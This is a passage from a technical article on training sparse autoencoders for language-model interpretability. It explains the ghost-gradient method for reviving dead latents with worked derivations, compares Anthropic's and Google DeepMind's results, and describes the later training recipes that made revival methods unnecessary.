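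*A note on ghost grads* warns of a subtler mistake that its author had seen in a couple of independent implementations, which added the decoder bias $b_d$ to the ghost output, as an ordinary decoder does. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ already includes $b_d$, so computing the residual subtracts it. If the ghost output also included $b_d$, the dead latents would have to learn to cancel it as well as predict the residual.

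Google DeepMind found that the exponential occasionally made training diverge when a supposedly dead latent fired strongly. A pre-activation of 10 gives an activation of 10 under a ReLU but about 22,000 under the exponential. Replacing $e^{z}$ with $e^{\min(z, 0)}$ stopped the divergence. This caps the ghost activation at 1 when a latent fires and leaves the gradient unchanged when it is silent.

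### A worked example

Suppose the residual on some input is $r = (2, 0)$, and the SAE has one dead latent, with decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and pre-activation $-3$. Its ghost activation is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, so $u$ has length 0.05. $\gamma$ scales $u$ to half the length of the residual, which is 1, so $\gamma$ is about 20 and the ghost output is $g = (0.6, 0.8)$. The difference $r - g$ is $(1.4, -0.8)$, which gives a squared error of $1.96 + 0.64 = 2.6$.

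To find the slope in the pre-activation, note that $e^z$ is its own derivative. With $\gamma$ constant, the derivative of $g$ is therefore $g$ itself, and

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\|g - r\|_2^2 = -2\,(r - g) \cdot g = -2\,(0.84 - 0.64) = -0.4$$

The slope is negative, so gradient descent raises the pre-activation. The SAE's own squared error on this input is 4, so $c = 4/2.6 \approx 1.54$, and the final rescaling makes the slope about $-0.62$. The ordinary loss would give a slope of zero.

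The decoder vector's gradient is $-2c\gamma e^{z}(r - g)$, so a descent step also moves the decoder vector in the direction of $r - g$, which turns it toward the residual. After one step with a learning rate of 0.05 and rescaling to unit length, the decoder vector is $(0.77, 0.64)$, and its cosine similarity with the residual has risen from 0.6 to 0.77.

A pre-activation of $-10$ would have given the same gradients, because the ghost activation would have been about 1,100 times smaller and $\gamma$ about 1,100 times larger. A lone dead latent can therefore get a strong gradient no matter how long ago it died.

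### When the pre-activation rises

Jermyn and Templeton explain that the output of the dead latents can increase only if their pre-activations become less negative. Since the scaling makes that output shorter than the residual, they expect the loss to tend to push the pre-activations up until the latents fire. They don't check this intuition directly, though the published formula makes that possible.

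Adding up the slopes for all the dead latents gives

$$\sum_{i \in D} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial z_i} = -2c\,(r - g) \cdot g$$

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the summed push on the pre-activations is proportional to $(r - g) \cdot g$. Because $g$ is half as long as $r$, this can be written in terms of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$(r - g) \cdot g = \frac{\|r\|_2^2}{4}\,(2\cos\theta - 1)$$

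Gradient descent raises the pre-activations only if $\cos\theta$ exceeds 1/2, which means that the ghost output $g$ must lie within 60 degrees of the residual. At wider angles, lengthening $g$ adds more error than it removes, even though $g$ is shorter than the residual, so gradient descent lowers the pre-activations to shrink it. The latent in the example had a cosine of 0.6, slightly above the threshold.

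Google DeepMind also differentiated the loss, and its summary includes a similar condition, that pre-activations rise "if the feature would be useful". A latent that has just died usually isn't useful yet. If its decoder vector is still close to random, its cosine with the residual in a 512-dimensional space will typically be around 0.04, far below 1/2. Such a latent can still recover because its decoder vector turns toward the residual even while the pre-activation is falling.

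The table shows the training of a latent whose decoder vector starts at $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the residual, and whose pre-activation starts at $-3$. The residual is again $(2, 0)$. No other latent is active on this input, so the encoder's input $\bar{x}$ is also $(2, 0)$. Each step applies plain gradient descent to the ghost loss with a learning rate of 0.05, then rescales the decoder vector to length one.

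| Step | Cosine with residual | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | −3.40 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −3.70 |
| 3 | 0.55 | −3.87 |
| 4 | 0.72 | −3.80 |
| 5 | 0.86 | −3.38 |
| 6 | 0.95 | −2.43 |
| 7 | 0.99 | −0.91 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

For the first three steps, the ghost loss pushes the latent's pre-activation further below zero. By then the decoder vector is within 60 degrees of the residual, and the pre-activation starts to rise, slowly at first and then faster. The latent fires after eight steps, with its decoder vector pointing almost exactly along the residual. Random re-initialization would not guarantee this alignment, and resampling would have pointed the latent at the whole input instead.

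Real training is harder because the residual points in a different direction on every input. The ghost loss raises a lone latent's pre-activation on inputs whose residuals lie within 60 degrees of its decoder vector and lowers it on all the others. The encoder vector can learn to separate the two groups, but the encoder bias sums the updates from all inputs, most of which will lower it. So the latent revives only if a group of inputs has residuals in a similar direction and the encoder can distinguish those inputs from the rest. This is a reasonable condition for a new latent, but much stricter than the stated intuition suggests.

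The scaling may also make it harder for a lone latent to specialize. Because $\gamma$ cancels the size of the ghost activation, an input with a pre-activation of $-1$ affects the decoder vector no more than one with a pre-activation of $-10$, if the residuals are the same. The decoder vector is therefore trained on all inputs, including those the encoder is least likely to respond to.

### Many dead latents at once

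An SAE usually has many dead latents, and each one's pre-activation rises if its own decoder vector has a positive dot product with $r - g$. Suppose $N$ dead latents have equal pre-activations and orthogonal decoder vectors. Each contributes only a small part of $g$, so a latent's pre-activation rises if its decoder vector's cosine similarity with the residual exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{N})$. This threshold is 0.5 for one latent but 0.05 for 100, and about 13% of random directions in 512 dimensions would exceed 0.05. Some latents' pre-activations can therefore start to rise while the summed push across all dead latents is still downward.

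All the dead latents share the same $\gamma$, so each one's gradient is weighted by its own $e^{z_i}$. A latent with a pre-activation of $-3$ gets about 1,100 times the weight of one at $-10$, so the ghost loss mostly trains the dead latents that are closest to firing. OpenAI's later AuxK loss, which is derived from ghost gradients, explicitly uses only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations.

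A less welcome effect is that the gradient for each dead latent depends on how many others are dead. Google DeepMind describes the gradient as inversely proportional to the number of dead latents, so the last dead latent in a wide SAE gets an update orders of magnitude larger than it would if many were dead. The exact relation depends on the decoder vectors. With $N$ dead latents and equal pre-activations, the weight on each falls as $1/N$ if their decoder vectors all point the same way, and as $1/\sqrt{N}$ if they are at right angles. There is no obvious reason why the update needed to revive one latent should depend on how many others are dead.

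Adam reduces the effect of these differences in size because it scales each update relative to the size of recent gradients. A dead latent's weights get gradients only from the ghost loss, so multiplying that loss by a constant barely changes their updates. The size matters more once the latent starts firing and ordinary gradients arrive, because Adam's running averages still reflect the ghost gradients.

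### The claims at launch

Jermyn and Templeton reported that SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead latents, and often none. They also reported that these SAEs performed at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling when both had the same number of live latents. The second result is more informative because latents could all stay alive by firing on inputs where they help little, which would lower performance per live latent.

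But they gave no figures for either claim, and they didn't say which models or SAE sizes they tested or whether the revived latents were interpretable. The note appeared in the same informal series as Anthropic's account of the ultralow density cluster.

Bloom's SAEs at first seemed to be strong independent evidence that ghost gradients worked. Bloom had been training SAEs with about 50,000 latents on a billion tokens, using three rounds of resampling, which took around 20 hours. With ghost gradients, SAEs with about 25,000 latents reached similar L0 and reconstruction quality after 300 million tokens and three hours. Across the 12 SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, the share of live latents ranged from 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last six.

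But these were the SAEs with the misplaced ReLU, so their dead latents got no ghost gradient in the encoder. After further experiments, Bloom concluded that the later layers had few dead latents mainly because the SAEs were smaller. A correct implementation did reduce the number of dead latents, but the original results are weak evidence of how well ghost gradients work. Bloom had also added a learning-rate warmup and initialized the decoder bias at the geometric median, either of which could have helped.

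### The cost argument

Jermyn and Templeton estimated that ghost gradients roughly double the compute needed to train an SAE of a given size. They argued that the method could still save compute, because more than half the latents in a very large SAE can easily be dead even with resampling. A smaller SAE with few dead latents may then provide as many live latents with less compute.

The break-even point is easy to work out. Suppose resampling leaves a share $p$ of the latents dead, and ghost gradients leave none but multiply the cost per latent by $k$. To match the live count of the resampled SAE, the ghost-gradient SAE needs only $1 - p$ times as many latents, at a relative cost of

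$$k\,(1 - p)$$

With $k = 2$, ghost gradients save compute only if more than half of the latents would otherwise be dead. At a dead share of 65%, the figure for Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, they would use 70% as much compute as the wider SAE. At 20%, they would use 160% as much. On compute alone, the method therefore makes sense for very wide SAEs but not for small ones.

Google DeepMind measured a 50% increase in the time for each gradient update, rather than a doubling, and attributes it to running the decoder twice. The ghost loss needs the same pre-activations as the ordinary loss, so a program can compute them once and use them for both. With a 50% increase ($k = 1.5$), the break-even share of dead latents falls to one third.

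Total training time rose by only about 25% or less, because loading and preparing the data took about as long as the updates. Google DeepMind also found that turning ghost gradients off partway through training, which would save more time, made little difference to the results. Gao and colleagues later reduced AuxK's overhead to about 10%.

All of these savings depend on ghost gradients keeping latents alive and useful at the scale where resampling fails. The January note included no separate evidence that they do. Within a month, Anthropic had found a bug in its implementation and seen little benefit in its first experiments on larger models.

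## Why ghost gradients were dropped

Anthropic dropped ghost gradients in March 2024, two months after introducing them, when other improvements to its training had made them unnecessary. In April, too late to affect that decision, Google DeepMind published a replication in which the method usually did worse than resampling. Google DeepMind traced the poor results to a flaw in the loss and offered a simple correction.

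### The bug and the withdrawal

By January, Anthropic had extended SAEs to models with billions of parameters, so ghost gradients had to help on large models to be worth using. In February, Tom Conerly reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a bug in the team's code had marked every latent as dead for the first $K$ steps of training. The ghost loss had therefore trained the whole SAE, including latents that were firing normally. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. That loss is the squared error plus the L1 penalty, without the ghost loss, so the difference reflects the quality of the SAE.

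The January results presumably came from the buggy code. If so, people who implemented Jermyn and Templeton's description got a method that Anthropic hadn't tested, and probably a weaker one.

Conerly also qualified the January claims. Ghost gradients had been a big improvement for one-layer models, but initial experiments on larger models showed little difference. The team didn't know whether ghost gradients would help larger models once it had changed other training settings. It also didn't feel it understood why or when the method worked, and expected that better versions existed.

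Templeton, Conerly and two colleagues at Anthropic dropped ghost gradients in the March issue. They wrote that other changes, including bug fixes, had lowered their training losses, and that they "no longer see meaningful improvements" from several earlier interventions. These included ghost gradients, as well as pruning and a change to Adam's beta1 setting, both recommended in February. The interventions had improved the training process of the time, but other changes had since superseded them.

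The new recipe, which appeared in April, left fewer than 1% of latents dead, and Anthropic had not seen resampling or ghost gradients lower the loss any further. The team was looking for changes that consistently cut the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified training at roughly the same loss. By that standard, a complicated method with no measurable benefit should be dropped. Dropping ghost gradients also saves compute. If only 1% of latents would otherwise die, the formula in the previous section implies that ghost gradients would multiply the compute per live latent by about 1.5 to 2, even if they revived every dead one.

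How much an intervention helps can depend on the rest of the training recipe, and Adam's beta1 setting is an example. Beta1 controls how much of Adam's running average of gradients carries over from one step to the next, and at zero Adam follows only the current gradient. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists zero as a setting that reduces dead latents in larger SAEs, but notes that Anthropic's April recipe uses 0.9. That same month, Google DeepMind announced that it had made zero its default because it sometimes helped and was otherwise neutral.

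### Google DeepMind's comparison

Senthooran Rajamanoharan carried out the replication at Google DeepMind. The main experiment used neuron activations from GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and compared four ways of training an SAE:

- standard training, with no method for reviving latents
- resampling
- the original ghost gradients
- ghost gradients with the loss multiplied by the fraction of latents that are dead

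For each method, Rajamanoharan plotted loss recovered against L0 over a range of sparsity levels. This is fairer than comparing one SAE from each method, because an SAE can recover more of the loss by using more latents per input.

The original ghost gradients kept latents alive and beat standard training, but they typically recovered less of the loss than resampling at the same L0. Multiplying the ghost gradients by the fraction of latents that were dead clearly improved the results and brought them reasonably close to those of resampling.

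Rajamanoharan then repeated many of the experiments on larger models, up to Pythia-2.8B. The rescaled loss consistently beat the original and overall performed about as well as resampling, particularly at an L0 between 20 and 100. The ranking of the methods did not change much with model size, which partly addresses Conerly's concern about larger models.

For the larger models, Rajamanoharan plotted the increase in the language model's loss instead of the share recovered. The share depends on how much damage it does to set the activations to zero, which varies enormously between parts of a model. Suppose that inserting an SAE raises the loss by 0.1. If zeroing the activations raises it by 0.5, the SAE recovers 80% of the loss, but if zeroing raises it by 8, the same SAE recovers almost 99%. Removing one layer of a deep model often does little damage, while removing the residual stream, the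 running sum to which every layer adds its output, is extremely destructive. (The residual stream has nothing to do with the SAE's residual $r$.)

The comparison covered the neurons of an MLP layer, the output of that layer, and the residual stream. Resampling did comparatively better on the neurons, and ghost gradients did better on the layer's output. This surprised Rajamanoharan, because the output is the neuron activations multiplied by a weight matrix, plus a constant, so one might expect similar curves at both sites. Insufficient tuning of the training settings for each site may explain the difference. But multiplying by a matrix also changes lengths and angles, and both methods depend on these. Resampling copies the direction of an input, while the ghost loss depends on the angle between the dead latents' output and the residual.

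Training with ghost gradients could also fail when the L1 penalty was very small, whereas training with resampling reliably converged. Rajamanoharan guesses that about 1,000 latents that fire on everything are enough for near-perfect reconstruction, so reviving the others would barely reduce the ordinary loss, but the ghost loss keeps pushing them to fire. This failure matters little in practice, because SAEs with such a small penalty have far too many active latents to be interpretable.

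Resampling remained the team's default, though it didn't fully solve the problem either. Another part of Google DeepMind's April post uses an SAE trained on GPT-2 XL in which most of the 131,072 latents were dead.

### How the number of dead latents changes the gradient

Rajamanoharan found the correction by differentiating the ghost loss. For one dead latent, let $a_i = \gamma e^{z_i}$ be the weight that its decoder vector gets in the ghost output $g$. With $\gamma$ and $c$ held constant, the gradients are

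$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial z_i} = -2c\,a_i\,(r - g)\cdot d_i$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial d_i} = -2c\,a_i\,(r - g)$$

A dead latent's gradient is proportional to its activation $a_i$ in the ghost output. The total ghost output has a fixed length, so as more latents die, each one's share of it shrinks, and so does its gradient.

How much smaller depends on the angles between the decoder vectors. Suppose $N$ dead latents have equal pre-activations, and the average cosine similarity between two of their decoder vectors is $\rho$. The sum of the decoder vectors then has length $\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\rho}$, so each latent has the weight

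$$a = \frac{\|r\|_2}{2\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 1$, this gives the $1/N$ relation from the previous section. With $\rho = 0$, roughly the value for random directions, it gives $1/\sqrt{N}$.

For an SAE with 131,072 latents, the table shows how many times larger the weight on each dead latent is when only one latent is dead than when 10% (about 13,107) are. The last column includes the correction, which multiplies the loss by 1/131,072 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second.

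| Similarity $\rho$ | Original loss | Loss multiplied by dead fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,107 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4,146 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 114 | 0.009 |

With the original loss, the last dead latent in this SAE gets a gradient between about 100 and 13,000 times larger than it would if it were one of 13,107. Multiplying by the dead fraction removes the difference completely if the decoder vectors all point the same way, and leaves a factor of about three if their similarity is 0.1. If they are random, it overcorrects, and the lone dead latent gets about 114 times too little. (In that case the right factor would be the square root of the dead fraction.)

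The similarity is probably somewhat above zero, because on each input the ghost loss pulls every dead latent's decoder vector toward the same $r - g$. When thousands of latents are dead, even a small similarity brings the relation close to $1/N$. Rajamanoharan presents the correction as an obvious fix and expects that more principled ones exist.

Because Adam largely cancels the size of a dead latent's gradients, the correction must help in some other way. It may help latents after they revive, while Adam's running averages still reflect the ghost gradients. If a latent's ghost gradients were 100 times larger than its ordinary ones, the average of their squares would take about 9,200 steps to decay to the ordinary level at Adam's default settings. Until then, the latent would learn from the ordinary loss more slowly than it should. Scaling down the ghost loss when few latents are dead would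 shorten this period. Rajamanoharan doesn't discuss Adam's role, and no experiment in the post isolates it.

### Why the bug may have helped

The same calculation may explain the effect of Anthropic's bug. When the code treats all 131,072 latents as dead, they all share the fixed ghost output. Suppose only 1% are actually dead and all the decoder vectors point the same way. Each dead latent's weight is then about 100 times smaller than without the bug. It is probably smaller still in practice, because live latents tend to have higher pre-activations and the exponential gives them a larger share. The bug would therefore have reduced gradients that were too large, much as the rescaled loss does.

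If this is right, the bug should help the original loss but not the rescaled one. With the rescaled loss, treating every latent as dead raises the dead fraction to 1, which offsets the smaller share. Rajamanoharan tested this on the MLP outputs of GELU-1L by treating all latents as dead for periods of 0 to 100,000 steps (about 410 million activation vectors). Results improved steadily with longer periods under the original loss but hardly changed under the rescaled one.

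The experiment favors Rajamanoharan's explanation without proving it. Ghost gradients might instead work by protecting latents early in training, before they have found a useful direction. But then a longer period should have helped with the rescaled loss too, unless that loss already protected all the latents that needed it. The experiment also independently confirms Conerly's odd finding, using loss recovered and L0 at Google DeepMind where Anthropic had used training loss.

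Deliberately copying the bug has a drawback. Before Rajamanoharan capped the exponential, training diverged more often when all latents got ghost gradients.

### The other scale factor

Rajamanoharan also tried removing $c$, the factor that makes the ghost loss equal to the ordinary squared error, while still multiplying by the dead fraction. The results were almost the same on GELU-1L and similar on the larger models.

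Rajamanoharan had seen $c$ as an extra incentive to work on badly reconstructed inputs, and an unnecessary one because the ghost loss already provides it. The published formula suggests an even simpler reason why $c$ makes little difference. Since $g$ is half as long as $r$, the squared error $\|g - r\|_2^2$ equals $\|r\|_2^2\,(1.25 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Therefore

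$$c = \frac{\|r\|_2^2}{\|g - r\|_2^2} = \frac{1}{1.25 - \cos\theta}$$

The length of the residual cancels, so $c$ depends only on the angle between $g$ and $r$. It is 0.8 when they are at right angles and always lies between 0.44 and 4. The rest of the loss gives more weight to badly reconstructed inputs, because doubling the length of the residual also doubles the length of $g$, which multiplies the squared error by four. $c$ instead gives somewhat more weight to inputs that the dead latents already predict well.

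### Why the two labs disagree about one-layer models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tested ghost gradients on one-layer models and came to opposite conclusions. At Anthropic, Jermyn and Templeton wrote in January that ghost gradients worked "significantly better" than resampling, and in February Conerly still called them a big improvement on one-layer models. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan found that resampling usually worked better.

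The comparisons held different things equal, which makes the disagreement harder to explain. Anthropic compared SAEs with the same number of live latents and found ghost gradients at least as good. If ghost gradients also leave fewer latents dead, they should have a further advantage between SAEs of the same total width, but they lost that comparison.

The bug is a more promising explanation. Anthropic's January results may have come from code that treated every latent as dead early in training. Google DeepMind also found that version to be better than the published one, which Rajamanoharan's main comparison used. The bug could therefore account for much of the gap, though the post doesn't show that the version with the bug would have beaten resampling.

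The choice of metrics may also explain part of resampling's advantage over the original ghost loss. Anthropic warns that L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Two methods with almost the same training loss can therefore look quite different on a plot of loss recovered against L0. But this instability alone is unlikely to have favored resampling so consistently across models.

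Google DeepMind may also have had a stronger version of resampling. Its team included Arthur Conmy, who had already found that lowering the learning rate after each reset improved the results.

A footnote in Google DeepMind's post probably misstates the ghost gradient loss. It describes the ghost output as half the length of the input activations, whereas Anthropic specifies half the length of the residual. If the footnote were right, the two labs would have tested different losses, and Google DeepMind's could have worked against its purpose. When the SAE leaves 10% of an input's squared length unexplained, the residual $r$ is 0.32 times as long as the input, so a ghost output $g$ half as long as the input would be about 1.6 times as long as the residual. The summed push on the pre-activations is proportional to $(r - g)\cdot g$, which is negative at every angle when $g$ is longer than $r$,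 so the loss would on balance push dead latents further from firing. Rajamanoharan reports that ghost gradients did keep latents alive.

Google DeepMind's evidence is stronger overall because it compared the methods over a range of sparsity levels on several models, while Anthropic stated its conclusions in its notes without showing the comparison. But the evidence applies to the loss as published, and Anthropic's better results may well have been real for the code it was running.

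### Did the method fail, lose or become redundant?

The *Primer*, published in May 2024, says that recent results had shown ghost gradients to be "suboptimal", and cites both labs. That statement combines two different findings, and readers could easily take it to mean that the method doesn't work.

Ghost gradients seem to have worked. Both labs found that they keep latents alive, and Google DeepMind got better results with them than with standard training. The failures it reported either occurred at sparsity penalties too low to be useful or came from the uncapped exponential, which was easy to fix.

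The original version of ghost gradients performed worse than resampling, at least in Google DeepMind's setup. The rescaled version performed as well as resampling, so the weakness lay in how the loss was scaled, not in the idea of training dead latents on the residual. Google DeepMind still kept resampling as its default because ghost gradients took more time per update and Rajamanoharan saw no compelling reason to switch.

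Anthropic dropped ghost gradients because it considered them redundant, and its April results support this for its own training recipe. If fewer than 1% of latents die, even a perfect method for reviving them can add very little. The finding also applies to resampling, which Anthropic dropped at the same time, so it isn't evidence that either method is better than the other. Anthropic measured training loss, and acknowledges that it had not addressed how far a lower loss differs from the real goal. It also left open the possibility that resampling low-value latents, rather than dead ones, would help.

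There is some evidence from outside Anthropic that changing the loss can remove the need for a revival method in a second architecture too. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. In a comment on them, Rajamanoharan wrote that replacing their L1 term with a version of Anthropic's new sparsity penalty made resampling unnecessary.

Such methods can still be useful for some SAEs. The two larger SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet ended with many dead latents. Several public software libraries also kept ghost gradients as an option.

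The AuxK loss of Gao and colleagues keeps the idea behind ghost gradients but doesn't scale the dead latents' combined output to a fixed length, so it avoids the flaw that Rajamanoharan identified. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that every major public SAE recipe its authors know of includes this loss or an equivalent, including Anthropic's original recipe, which used resampling. In a stress test without the loss, 61% to 83% of the latents in the paper's standard SAEs were dead at the three layers examined, and 54% to 69% were dead in a repeat on Gemma 2 2B. With the loss, at least 99% of latents stayed alive in the main experiments.

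## Loss and initialization changes that replaced both methods at Anthropic

Resampling and ghost gradients both act on latents that have already died. The recipe Anthropic published in April 2024 instead changes the loss, the starting weights and the training schedule so that fewer latents die, and it includes no method for reviving dead ones. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, built on JumpReLU, brought back a small loss for silent latents.

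### The April 2024 recipe

The SAE computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$ and $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$, and training minimizes the average over the data of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The encoder now receives $x$ itself, whereas Bricken and colleagues gave it $x - b_d$. In the older design, a change in $b_d$ shifted every pre-activation, which was the only way another part of the SAE could revive a dead latent. Under the new recipe, no other part of the SAE can revive a latent that is inactive on all the data, so the recipe has to rely entirely on preventing latents from dying.

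**Free decoder norms.** Bricken and colleagues fixed every decoder vector at length one. Without some limit on length, an SAE trained with a plain L1 penalty could halve its activations and double its decoder vectors, which would halve the penalty without changing the output. Multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector prevents this, so the lengths can vary. Anthropic believes this was the most important change but doesn't explain why.

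The gradients suggest one reason. Write $u_i$ for the unit vector along $d_i$. For a latent that fires,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \|d_i\|_2\,(\lambda - 2\,r \cdot u_i), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \|d_i\|_2} = f_i\,(\lambda - 2\,r \cdot u_i)$$

The same bracketed term appears in both expressions, so an unhelpful latent shrinks in two ways. When the decoder vector's length was fixed, training could reduce the latent's contribution only by lowering its pre-activation, and each such step brought the pre-activation closer to zero. Now training can also shorten the decoder vector, which reduces the contribution but leaves the latent firing and therefore trainable.

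**Tied initialization.** The decoder vectors start in random directions with a fixed length between 0.05 and 1, and the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose. All biases start at zero. A latent's first pre-activation is therefore $d_i \cdot x$, so it fires only on inputs that have a positive dot product with its decoder vector. If the SAE's output is still small, the residual $r$ is close to $x$, and $r \cdot d_i$ is positive whenever the latent fires. The reconstruction term then increases the activation of every firing latent. With independent random encoders, it would decrease the activation of about half of them.

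This argument fails if the initial output is too large. For random decoder vectors of length $s$, about half the latents fire on any input, and their combined output is on average

$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{m s^2}{2n}\,x$$

With 512 input entries, 131,072 latents and $s = 0.05$, the output is about 0.32 times the input. With $s = 0.1$, which Anthropic suggests as a reasonable default, it is 1.28 times the input, so the residual points away from $x$ and the latents have to shrink together before the reconstruction term pushes any of them up. Anthropic had noticed that the reconstruction loss at initialization rises with $m$, and warned that this might cause problems for sufficiently large SAEs.

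**A gradual sparsity penalty.** The coefficient $\lambda$ rises linearly from zero to its final value, typically 5, over the first 5% of training (10,000 steps in a 200,000-step run). Anthropic scales the data so that inputs have an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, so the dot product of an input with a random unit direction is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1. A latent's activation grows only if $r \cdot u_i$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. While the residual $r$ is still close to $x$, about 99% of the untrained latents that fire on an input would fall short of this threshold at $\lambda = 5$. About 62% would exceed it at $\lambda = 1$, a fifth of the way up the ramp, and all of them would at zero. Anthropic's February diagnosis was that the L1 penalty kills latents before they learn a useful direction. The ramp addresses this by giving them time to learn one before the penalty reaches full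 strength.

**Gradient clipping.** Anthropic scales the gradient down to norm 1 whenever its norm across all the weights exceeds 1. This limits the damage from a single unusual batch. With the recipe's Adam settings and no clipping, one gradient 100 times the usual size would move a weight about as far as 30 ordinary steps, easily enough to push a weak latent below zero on every input. Anthropic suggests that a better initialization might make clipping unnecessary.

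The learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of training, so updates become steadily less likely to kill latents that are close to dying. The default rate, 0.00005, is also a twentieth of the 2023 value. Training is shorter too, with 200,000 steps of 4,096 vectors each. That is about 820 million vectors, a tenth of the number Bricken and colleagues used. They reported that high learning rates and long runs had both increased the number of dead latents.

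### Which change did the work?

Anthropic had not ablated every decision and thought the recipe could likely be simplified. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI later tested tied initialization separately. The best evidence on the free decoder norms comes from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who trained two versions of Gated SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The first kept the plain L1 penalty and used resampling, but around 40% of its latents at layer 20 were still dead. The second weighted the penalty by the decoder norms, as Anthropic does, and no longer needed resampling. It reconstructed about as well as the first at a given sparsity.

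Both versions had tied initialization and a gradual sparsity penalty, so neither was enough on its own. This supports Anthropic's view that the norms mattered most. But the comparison isn't a clean ablation, because the second version also started with shorter decoder vectors and let an auxiliary loss specific to Gated SAEs train the decoder.

### Under 1% dead, then 65%

With the April recipe, fewer than 1% of latents failed to fire in 10 million samples. Anthropic had scaled SAEs to several million latents "without issues" on models of various sizes. At that width, its 2023 setup had often produced many dead latents or many near-copies of the same latent.

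The new SAEs were also sparse, so their latents weren't avoiding death just by firing on every input. On the MLP activations of a one-layer model, an SAE with 131,072 latents and $\lambda = 5$ had about 39 active latents per input and recovered 96.4% of the language model's loss. For the middle layer of a four-layer model, the figures were 70 active latents and 92.9%.

A month later, Templeton and colleagues published the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, trained with the same recipe. On the same test, the share of dead latents rose from about 2% in the SAE with 1 million latents to 65% in the one with 34 million. For every 100 latents added, the number of live latents grew by 54 between the 1 million and 4 million sizes, but by only 31 between 4 million and 34 million.

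The recipe therefore solved the problem for SAEs with up to about a million latents on this model but not for much wider ones. Templeton and colleagues don't explain the increase, though they expected better training procedures to reduce it. Three features of the setup may have contributed.

The initialization is one possible cause. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, but if it were 4,096, an SAE with 34 million latents and decoder vectors of length 0.05 would start with an output about ten times as long as the input. Anthropic may have used shorter vectors in this run.

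Larger SAEs also get less training per latent. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of steps for the 34-million-latent SAE to minimize the loss for a fixed compute budget. As the budget grows, the best number of latents rises somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so a latent for a rare concept is trained on fewer relevant inputs. A run that minimizes the loss for its compute budget may still leave many latents dead.

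Finally, testing on a fixed number of tokens makes more latents appear dead in wide SAEs. All three SAEs had fewer than 300 active latents per token. If 300 were active per token and the activity were spread evenly, each latent would fire about 2,900 times in 10 million tokens in the smallest SAE, but only about 90 times in the largest. Actual firing rates vary by several powers of ten, so some latents that failed the test may have represented very rare concepts, though this seems unlikely to explain most of the dead latents in the largest SAE.

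### How Google DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs avoid dead latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' July 2024 JumpReLU SAEs consistently had few dead latents, with no revival method and no auxiliary loss. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents each for 8 billion tokens on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one in 10 million tokens, which in their sample of about 10 million meant at most one firing. By the same measure, TopK SAEs trained with OpenAI's AuxK loss also consistently had few dead latents.

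One likely reason is that their sparsity penalty doesn't act on the encoder. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, and its only gradient goes to the thresholds. All other weights train purely to reconstruct the input, so the constant downward push that drives latents below zero under L1 is gone. For latent $i$, with threshold $\theta_i$, the gradient of the expected loss is

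$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot r \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold. The first term in the bracket measures how much the borderline activations help the reconstruction. If they help by more than $\lambda$, the threshold falls and the latent fires more often. Otherwise the threshold rises.

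During training, this gradient is estimated from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. An inactive latent can therefore still get a signal if its pre-activation is just below the threshold. But the window extends only 0.0005 below the threshold, on data scaled to a mean squared length of 1. A latent whose pre-activations all fall below the window gets no signal that could reactivate it, just like a dead ReLU latent.

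The JumpReLU SAEs also used tied initialization and a ramp for $\lambda$ over the first 10,000 steps, both adopted from Anthropic, so the activation function wasn't the only thing keeping latents alive. As a side effect of keeping latents alive, JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These frequently active latents tended to be less interpretable, but they never made up more than 0.06% of the total, or about 80 latents.

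*Gemma Scope* (2024) applied the same loss and threshold training on a much larger scale, releasing over 2,000 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a JumpReLU variant that trains toward a chosen L0 with the penalty $\lambda(L_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that with such a quadratic penalty, a large fraction of latents die if L0 falls toward the target too fast, and that finding a suitable $\lambda$ takes repeated runs. The shape of the penalty explains much of this. With a target of 100, the push toward sparsity is 99 times as strong at an L0 of 10,000 as at 200, so it is strongest early in training.

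### The January 2025 recipe

Through 2024, Anthropic kept weighting the L1 penalty by decoder norms. In a Transformer Circuits Thread post on crosscoders (SAEs that read from and reconstruct several layers at once), it weighted the penalty on each latent by the sum of that latent's decoder norms across the layers. In January 2025, Anthropic adopted JumpReLU and changed most of the other settings.

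| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
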